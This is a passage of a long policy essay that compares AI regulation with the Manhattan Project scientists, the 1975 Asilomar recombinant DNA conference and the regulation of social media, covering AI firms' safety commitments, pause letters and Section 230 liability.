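Grace also doubts the importance of the letter that Szilárd and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It led to a committee on uranium, which does not appear to have caused the American programme to accelerate later. British calculations that reached Washington in 1941 probably did more to speed it up. Posner, however, writes that the letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". If Grace is right, Szilárd deserves less blame for starting the American project, as well as less credit for restraining the German one.

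### Rotblat, the Franck Report and the petition

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, is the usual example of a scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. By his account, General Leslie Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat stayed until December, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

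Rotblat's opposition to nuclear weapons was clearly sincere, but it may not have been his only reason for leaving the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British also pushed him out. A dispute with the Americans over French scientists had given Britain a reason to remove anyone who wasn't British from its team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in occupied Poland. The project continued after he left, and he published his own account only in 1985.

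Scientists at the University of Chicago tried to change the policy from inside. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, sent the government a report dated 11 June 1945. The committee advised against using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan because it expected this to start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. It recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

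In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) shows that the Franck Report had little chance of changing the decision. The committee advising President Truman had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a note that played it down. Four days later, an official panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

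In July Szilárd collected 70 signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them. Army officials delayed it, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. Not every scientist in Chicago agreed with the petition. In a poll of 150 scientists there that month, only about 13% chose options that ruled out military use of the bomb in that war.

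### Four verdicts on the scientists

Writers on AI have drawn very different conclusions from these events, and some hold the scientists responsible. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* quotes Rotblat's admission that "We, scientists, have a great deal to answer for." This view most directly implies that AI researchers should refuse dangerous work or resign.

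Posner sees the atomic scientists as tragic figures who understood the danger and could not prevent it. If that is also true of AI engineers, someone else has to set limits on AI. Posner has called for regulating the most advanced AI the way governments regulate drugs.

*Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) offers a more fatalistic version of the comparison, drawing on a history of the bomb for reasons people built something they feared. One was that an enemy might build it first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, wrote that a bomb might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill so many civilians, but they wanted one as a counter-threat in case Germany had it. Others thought that nobody could stop a scientific discovery. Tallarita concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is possible, for some of the same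 reasons. This reading is convenient for developers because it leaves hardly anyone to blame. Hinton said in 2023 that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

Whether the atomic scientists were to blame for the bomb or powerless to stop it depends on the date. Early in 1939 a few laboratories controlled the important results, which might have stayed secret for longer if Joliot had agreed to withhold publication. By June 1945 the army had nearly finished the bomb and did not need the scientists' consent. An AI researcher who takes this history seriously would object early, while the work still depends on a small number of people.

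Another reading treats the scientists as the proper authorities on the danger and blames the government for ignoring them. Senator Edward Markey made this argument in *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (Scientific American, 2023). He wanted international cooperation, as Oppenheimer had, and broad regulation by Congress. But two of the bills he asked Congress to start with covered children's online privacy and algorithms, and he had introduced versions of both in 2021, so the comparison can't have prompted them and mainly helped to justify them.

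David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, also spoke as an expert when he resigned in autumn 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. His proposal draws on the nuclear power industry's decades of experience with inspections and accident reports, and has little to do with Los Alamos.

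It is difficult to treat the scientists as authorities because they disagreed with one another, and the panel that backed military use admitted that it had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. The public may also draw its own conclusions from a warning. After the war, scientists campaigned to convince Americans that the bomb was too dangerous for any one country to keep. The historian David Hecht, interviewed in The Bowdoin Orient's *Reflections on science history* (2026), says that they frightened people, but most Americans responded by wanting more bombs than anyone else. Hecht still thinks fear can be useful. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests depended partly on awareness of the danger, but it passed once policymakers were satisfied that they could test underground.

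Klare (2025), in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, puts more of the blame on the state. He defines an Oppenheimer moment as one when senior officials release a potentially cataclysmic technology without rigorous safeguards, and he applies the term to President Trump's AI plan of July 2025. His remedy is to demand those safeguards. However, he compares Trump to Oppenheimer rather than to Truman, the president who decided to use the bomb.

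### Employees and owners

All these readings assume that AI developers resemble the atomic scientists, but "developers" covers both executives and their staff.

| | Atomic scientists in 1945 | AI executives | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the technology | The US government | Their company | Their employer |
| Power over its use | They could advise | They decide whether to release it | They can advise or threaten to leave |
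| Public warnings | Wartime secrecy forbade them | Free to make them | Mostly free, apart from trade secrets |
| Effect of refusing to work | Very little by that summer | Could stop their company, though not its rivals | Potentially large if many refuse together |

The comparison fits executives worst, because Oppenheimer worked for the government and could not have sold the bomb, withheld it or chosen its targets. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, a newsletter from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies, instead imagines Oppenheimer in 1945 as the head of a private company that will sell Truman the bomb only on conditions, including a kill switch that disarms it near cities. The piece criticises Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. It argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, the elected government should decide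 how to use it.

The argument about democratic authority is serious, but the invented case is biased toward its conclusion. Truman would have had only one supplier, whereas the Pentagon can buy AI from several. A company that refuses to allow one kind of use is also not claiming the right to use the weapon itself. The real scientists asked for a public demonstration much like the imaginary company's, and the government's refusal is one of the main reasons people still argue about Hiroshima.

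### Gibbons on sole authority

Rebecca Gibbons compares AI executives with the American president instead. The president has sole authority to order a nuclear attack, meaning that nobody else has to agree. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in September 2026, Gibbons points out that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei are also individuals making decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's authority. Members of Congress have proposed limiting it for first strikes, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to approve a launch. Gibbons finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to how much responsibility one person can hold. It also suggests a similar remedy for AI, which is to require someone else's approval before a release.

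The comparison doesn't hold for how the two technologies cause harm. Nuclear missiles could kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas an AI model does harm later, when people use it to attack computer systems or develop biological weapons. A company therefore has some time to notice misuse and can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. Gibbons also quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

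Executives' authority is also less complete than a president's. The Trump administration twice delayed new models in the summer of 2026, and a board can dismiss its chief executive. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman says trust me* that when an interviewer asked Altman in 2023 why people should trust him with so much power, he answered, "You shouldn't." Altman added that his board could fire him. It did so five months later, but he was back within days because almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. The failure of this formal check supports Gibbons's worry, but the episode also showed that AI researchers acting together can have far more power than Szilárd's 70 signatories did.

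### Whether the comparison flatters its users

An executive who accepts a comparison with Oppenheimer admits some guilt but also implies that the company's product is as important as the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who also worked on the bomb, made a similar complaint about Oppenheimer. According to his friend Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann used to say that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

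Critics of the AI industry have extended this to its warnings in general. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the industry. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that the story leaves OpenAI and Anthropic well placed to profit. In September 2026 Altman talked about the personal strain of leading OpenAI and said that safety should determine how fast it moved, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Three weeks later the journalist Kate Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, objected to the attention paid to executives' consciences, saying that such talk is useful to chief executives because it replaces discussion of regulating their companies.

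The best reply to the claim that warnings about AI are advertising is that some of the people giving them have made personal sacrifices, and it is hard to see why they would promote a former employer's products. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up OpenAI shares worth about $1.7 million so that he could criticise the company, although OpenAI later let him keep them. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) says that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to AI safety in September 2026. Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards.

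Executives who give warnings and keep building have given up much less. They may still be sincere, since someone can believe a product is dangerous and also enjoy being important. Support for rules that would bind their own companies is better evidence of sincerity than expressions of regret. Amodei's proposal to let a federal agency block releases would take away a decision he now makes himself, although the worry about regulatory capture applies to it too.

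## The Asilomar conference as a model for self-restraint

In AI policy, "Asilomar" has come to stand for the idea that the people who build a dangerous technology can spot the danger first and write the safety rules themselves. In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone some of their own experiments, and everyone complied. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried such self-policing since the physicists' campaign for secrecy. Leó Szilárd's pact from that campaign collapsed in 1939 because one important laboratory would not join it.

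### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned him to object. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg dismissed the objection at first. He then talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

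By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, said they would hold off on two types of experiment and asked scientists around the world to do the same:

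- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

They recommended only careful thought for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. They proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were worried about potential risks and had little data on actual ones.

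### The conference and the guidelines

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The 155 participants were 83 people from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The organisers limited attendance and mostly invited people who were doing recombinant DNA research, planning it or able to judge its hazards. A Soviet delegation and scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended, but China and the global South had no representatives. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent.

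Until the end, the organisers doubted that the participants would agree on anything. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the research should simply go ahead. On the last evening, lawyers described what might happen to scientists whose organisms hurt somebody. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists there recalls that their job was to make the scientists understand how severely society would punish an accident. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the talks frightened people into producing recommendations the next day. Nearly all the participants supported the recommendations in a show of hands, but Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against them.

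The basic principle was that precautions should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
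| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that might create a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

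The Asilomar participants thought nobody should yet do certain experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on these recommendations. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, they combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave

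10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10 survivors.

A 10-litre spill would leave about 100,000 surviving bacteria. The weakened strain protected well against a splash but much less well against a large accident, which helps explain why the rules also required physical barriers.

The feared accidents never happened. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) counts millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Biologists also discovered that DNA moves between species in nature. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as this evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some had become school exercises.

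### Why the pause held

Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that such a tiny field could keep things more or less "under control". In a group that small, other scientists would probably have found out if someone broke the pause.

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. This explains obedience to the 1976 guidelines better than it explains the earlier pause, which had no official enforcement. Even scientists who disagreed with the pause observed it, and Grace gives most of the credit to informal pressure within the profession.

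It also helped that Berg's committee could say exactly which experiments it meant. A biologist knew before starting whether a project involved tumour viruses or new antibiotic resistance. The committee kept the list short, partly so that other scientists would accept it. Nobody was being asked to stop indefinitely, because a conference was planned, and the pause lasted seven months.

Scientists in the field were not yet divided over money, but they came close. Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb (2025) argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if the news had come out then, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

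### A success story or a closed meeting

Berg was proud of the conference. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, he emphasised that scientists had raised the concerns themselves, before politicians, religious groups or journalists did. Berg and Singer argue that this openness earned public trust and helped to prevent restrictive national laws. They also recommend the approach to other fields, because the rules started strict and loosened as scientists learned more. Governments, by contrast, often regulate a hazard only after it has hurt people, or keep strict rules long after learning that the risk is small.

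MIRI commissioned Grace's study to find out whether this success story was true and what it might teach people worried about AI. Grace concluded that the scientists achieved their immediate aims: the pause held, the conference reached agreement and laboratories became safer. But Grace also found that the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against real ones. The weakened *E. coli*, for example, proved hardier than its designers believed.

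Grace gives an example that matters for AI, in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an escape. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay its destruction by about a month.

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and society, criticise the Asilomar scientists for reducing the question to the risk they understood best, an accidental escape from a laboratory. The organisers left ethics and the deliberate misuse of biology off the agenda. Participants barely considered ecology and did not discuss releasing modified organisms on purpose, which later became one of the main issues in the fight over genetically modified crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained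 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

On this view, self-regulation was largely a tactic for keeping legislators out. Berg's own recollections partly confirm this. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes him as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. They could sincerely want safe laboratories as well as freedom from Congress, but the people who set the rules had a strong interest in letting the research continue.

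Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left ethics out deliberately, because they had little time and the applications were still speculative. That is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting, and a broader agenda might well have prevented any agreement. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet Union had recently started a huge secret biological weapons programme, and according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. Discussing weapons probably wouldn't have stopped them, since their government had already signed a treaty banning such weapons. But it might have made the other participants less confident that accidents were the main danger.

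The experience of Massachusetts also weakens the idea that outsiders' rules would have crippled the science. Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily banned some of the research and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that local regulation around Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

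### Promises and requests

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the meeting, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of ethical self-government, as a needless disruption of good science, or as an elitist attempt to escape oversight (Cernea Clark, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 2025). The organisers invited many more young researchers, social scientists and people from poorer countries than in 1975. Just before the meeting, Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, argued that the original conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider global public concerns about new technologies (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

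Because the participants represented so many interests, they published 27 documents called "entreaties" instead of a single statement. Each needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of language to contrast these with the 1975 statement. The scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so it doesn't commit its signatories to anything a regulator could ratify.

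The contrast between promises and requests is slightly oversimplified, because Berg's committee also made requests of the NIH, and a regulator can adopt a good proposal from people who have promised nothing. Cobb thinks the more detailed entreaties could be a starting point for regulation. The distinction is still very useful for judging what AI developers have taken from Asilomar.

### The 2017 principles and the 2023 pause letter

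In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, executives and other experts to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk signed. One principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

The institute copied the original conference's location, its reliance on invited experts and its search for consensus, but not its graded precautions, and no funder was prepared to enforce the results. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) find many of the principles vague, such as the call for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, but credit them with influencing later statements of AI ethics. None of the 23 principles specifies which experiments researchers should stop, and the signatories' companies went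 on to compete fiercely.

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted the Asilomar principles, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The biologists' pause was about as long as the one proposed, but it may not have been the main model. The letter didn't include recombinant DNA among its examples of technologies that society had already paused, which were human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics.

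The two letters also differ in whether the signatories were restricting their own work. In 1974 the leaders of the field put off their own experiments and asked others to join them. In 2023 most of the signatories were not training large models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Musk signed, and launched a rival AI company the same year. The letter was therefore mostly a request, and no leading developer stopped because of it. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that its talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the companies and the harm their products were already doing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that one purpose was to start a public conversation, and the letter was more successful at that.

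### The companies' own commitments

The companies' promises about their own conduct are closer to what the biologists did, although few people describe them as another Asilomar. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to label AI-generated content. None of these promises required them to pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

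Anthropic's policy of September 2023 has the clearest link to biology. Its "AI Safety Levels" require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and the company said it had loosely modelled them on laboratory biosafety levels, which grew partly out of Asilomar. This borrowing suggests that biology did influence the policy, though more through its system of laboratory safety than through the story of the conference. In May 2025 the scheme led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of its third level, because the company could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

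Anthropic had also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It weakened that promise in early 2026, arguing that it would do little good to pause alone while competitors continued. Berg's colleagues could expect everyone else to stop too, which made their promise much easier to keep.

Legislators have since turned some of the companies' promises into law, much as the NIH turned the biologists' recommendations into rules. A September 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The NIH specified which precautions each type of experiment required, but the California law leaves most such decisions to each company, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

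### Appeals for restraint in 2026

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson called on AI companies to restrain themselves, and Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for slower development. None of the four is known to have based his appeal on Asilomar, and the idea that a company should be careful with a dangerous product needs little support from precedent.

Johnson's appeal reverses the roles of 1975. The biologists limited themselves partly because they feared what Congress might do, whereas Johnson leads one of its chambers. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, describes lawmakers as more willing than before to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly. A request for self-restraint is likely to work better when companies expect a law if they refuse. Legislators who regret not regulating social media have a further reason not to rely on requests.

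The slowdown that the executives asked for would need their rivals' agreement, so their request was more like a plea than like the 1974 letter. Technology executives did at least make a promise when they accepted a voluntary code of conduct at their meeting with President Trump.

### Which causes are present in AI

| What helped in 1974 and 1975 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few laboratories could do the work | Partly present: few companies can train the most capable models, but many people can modify published ones |
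| One public funder paid for most of it | Absent: private money pays for most of it |
| Scientists could name the risky experiments in advance | Mostly absent |
| Leading researchers stopped their own work | Rare, and usually limited to one model or one company |
| Pausing cost little and had an expected end | Absent for companies with investors and rivals |
| Scientists feared legislation and lawsuits | Present |

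The best reason for optimism is that only a few companies lead the field. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that the people in charge of it could meet in one room, as the biologists did. But they work for competing companies in two rival countries, and their restraint doesn't bind anyone who obtains a finished model. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released* describes an example that participants discussed at the 2025 meeting. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences, had left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the data back in and released the result.

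No AI funder has the NIH's power. The nearest equivalent would be control over chips or cloud computing. Governments could use that control to enforce an agreement among companies, but then the restraint would no longer be purely voluntary.

It is also harder to say in advance what AI developers should stop doing. The biologists could judge an experiment by its ingredients, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. There is no agreed measure of what counts as "more powerful than GPT-4", and a limit on computing power goes out of date as algorithms improve. Some activities are easier to name, such as letting AI systems run AI research without human supervision, or publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon. A short list of such activities would be closer to Berg's letter than a general pause.

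Of the differences, commercial pressure worried Berg most. Blue and Hogan quote his 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this approach. Participants in the 1975 conference had reached a similar conclusion at a reunion in 2000, partly because companies had become so powerful in genetics. Cobb applies the point to AI and thinks little can now be done to regulate it until the harm becomes overwhelming.

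That is probably too pessimistic. Biotechnology companies followed the 1976 guidelines although nobody could force them to, and Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities, since they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. Companies can evidently accept existing rules, but they are less likely to have agreed to write those rules, and to stop work in the meantime, with billions of dollars at stake.

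AI has become more like recombinant DNA in two respects since Grace compared them in 2015. AI researchers then rarely led the efforts to reduce AI's risks, and the dangers that most concerned MIRI seemed at least fifteen years away. The biologists, by contrast, were eminent in their field and worried about experiments they could do the following week. Today many of the best-known AI researchers are worried, and some of the dangers, such as AI systems that break into computers, have already arrived. These changes make another Asilomar easier to convene, but companies still have commercial reasons to keep going.

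The biologists were also lucky that their experiments kept proving harmless. Each harmless result was a reason to relax the rules, so the scientists who had accepted strict limits in 1975 got most of their freedom back within a few years. If AI models keep getting more capable, the evidence may instead support tighter limits, and companies would have to accept restrictions that become more expensive over time.

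## Social media as the argument for regulating AI early

Legislators who regret how they handled social media are reluctant to let AI companies regulate themselves. Senators of both parties expressed that regret on 16 May 2023, at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. The subcommittee's chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment", according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

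In this analogy, the danger is that a product reaches everyone before there are rules for it. Blumenthal blamed Congress's inaction for online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children, and wanted to deal with AI "before the threats and the risks become real". He proposed requiring companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. He also wanted to ban a few uses outright.

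Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, went further. In the rush transcript published by Hendrix (2023), he pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to rely on existing regulators.

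The senators blamed both the companies and themselves. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, recalled that the government's attitude to online platforms had been "Get out of the way". When he added that he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome, Altman said, "Me, either." Politicians rarely use a historical analogy that puts them at fault. But a senator loses little by admitting a failure he shares with hundreds of colleagues, and the admission is also an argument for giving Congress a larger role.

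Altman agreed that AI needed regulation but rejected the comparison with social media. "This is not social media," he told the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who was worried about false election information. He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change what it writes, although the result may still spread through social media. He also said that OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" and would be happy for people to use its products less, because it was short of chips. OpenAI has since narrowed that difference by testing advertisements in ChatGPT, starting in early 2026.

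Blumenthal repeated the comparison. In July 2023 he said the mistake on social media was "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September he warned that AI would be even harder to contain than social media if regulation came too late (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). That month he and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced AI and deny AI companies legal immunity.

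### First and second contact

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had made a broader version of the argument two months before the hearing. Harris used to work on design ethics at Google, and Raskin invented infinite scroll, which loads new posts as a user reaches the bottom of a page. They founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against products designed to capture attention. In the Center's talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023), they describe social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI and large language models as the second.

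Harris and Raskin argued that AI was already part of the problem with social media. Platforms earned money from advertising, so they used simple AI to show people the posts that would maximise engagement, which could cause harm without anyone intending it. Generative AI creates content as well as selecting it, so they expected it to do more damage if companies released it under the same commercial pressure.

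In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined Harris and Raskin in arguing that social media has been hard to correct, even though everyone now knows its drawbacks, because too many institutions have become entangled with it. Politicians campaign on the platforms and small businesses advertise there. The three therefore want to slow AI down before people depend on it, and to make companies show that a model is safe, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Harris and Raskin mostly blame the race between companies, which would push even a careful one to hurry.

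Harari and colleagues overstate what is known about this first contact with AI when they write that the AI behind social media "unraveled democracy". In experiments during the 2020 American election, researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one. After three months, the users' political polarisation had not measurably changed. The experiments can't rule out slower effects on a whole society, but they suggest that the ranking algorithm was not the simple cause of polarisation that the talk describes.

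### Five shared attributes

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier compare the two technologies more systematically in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024). They identify five attributes of social media that have harmed society and that AI shares.

| Attribute | On social media | The worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Platforms put engagement above everything else | A chatbot recommends a product because its maker paid |
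| Surveillance | Companies collect data to target advertisements | An assistant has to know everything about its user |
| Virality | Outrage and falsehood spread fastest | AI makes false content, and fake people to share it, cheaply |
| Lock-in | Users can't leave without losing their friends | Users can't take a personalised assistant to a rival company |
| Monopolisation | A few companies dominate and then exploit their users | The same companies, or new ones like them, dominate AI |

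This comparison is better than most because it rests on a structural similarity in business incentives. It also leads to more specific remedies. Sanders and Schneier want disclosure of training data, limits on advertising, stronger antitrust enforcement and rules that let users move their data to a competitor. They also propose government-built AI systems under democratic control.

The five attributes don't fit AI equally well. The warning about advertising looks accurate now that ChatGPT has advertisements. Monopolisation is more doubtful. A social network is useful because other people are on it, so the largest one tends to keep growing, but a chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends have it. Several companies still compete closely to make the best models, and others give theirs away. The cost of chips may eventually drive out some competitors, but that would be a different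 cause from the one that favours large social networks.

Sanders and Schneier thought in 2024 that it was "not too late". They returned to the comparison at the end of 2025 in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, where they asked whether AI would end up controlling people as social media had.

### Section 230 and text written by AI

The legal immunity that Blumenthal called a past mistake comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It dealt with two earlier court rulings that had let online services protect themselves from liability by removing nothing. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not responsible for a libel it had carried, because it didn't review what people posted. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be responsible, because Prodigy did remove some offensive posts.

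Under Section 230, a website is not treated as the publisher of information that others provide. The law also protects websites that remove material in good faith. It has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and copyright. Graham told the 2023 hearing about a mother who complains to a company three times that other users are bullying her child, and who can't sue when the child kills herself. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that nobody wanted to do that again.

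Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provides its words. The law counts anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and providers have no immunity for their own content. Marcus made the same distinction at the hearing, between reproducing content and generating it. It would probably work out roughly like this:

| What happens | Does Section 230 protect the company? |
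|---|---|
| A user posts a lie about somebody on a social network | Yes, in most cases |
| A search engine shows a lie copied from somebody else's page | Usually |
| A chatbot finds the lie on a page and repeats it in its own words | Disputed |
| A chatbot makes up the lie | Probably not |
| A user copies the chatbot's lie to another company's social network | The network probably has immunity, but the chatbot's developer probably doesn't |

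Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to agree during a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, when he suggested that an AI system that writes a poem or a polemic does more than select or digest other people's material. Lawyers can still argue that a chatbot only rearranges what it learned from others, or that the user who wrote the prompt is the real author. Courts have protected search engines that extract and summarise text, so the argument has some chance for a chatbot that sticks closely to its sources, but it is much weaker for one that invents a criminal accusation.

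Altman didn't claim the immunity at the hearing and said that Section 230 was not "even the right framework". The following month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to rule out the immunity for AI. When Hawley tried to pass the bill without a formal vote in December 2023, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz objected.

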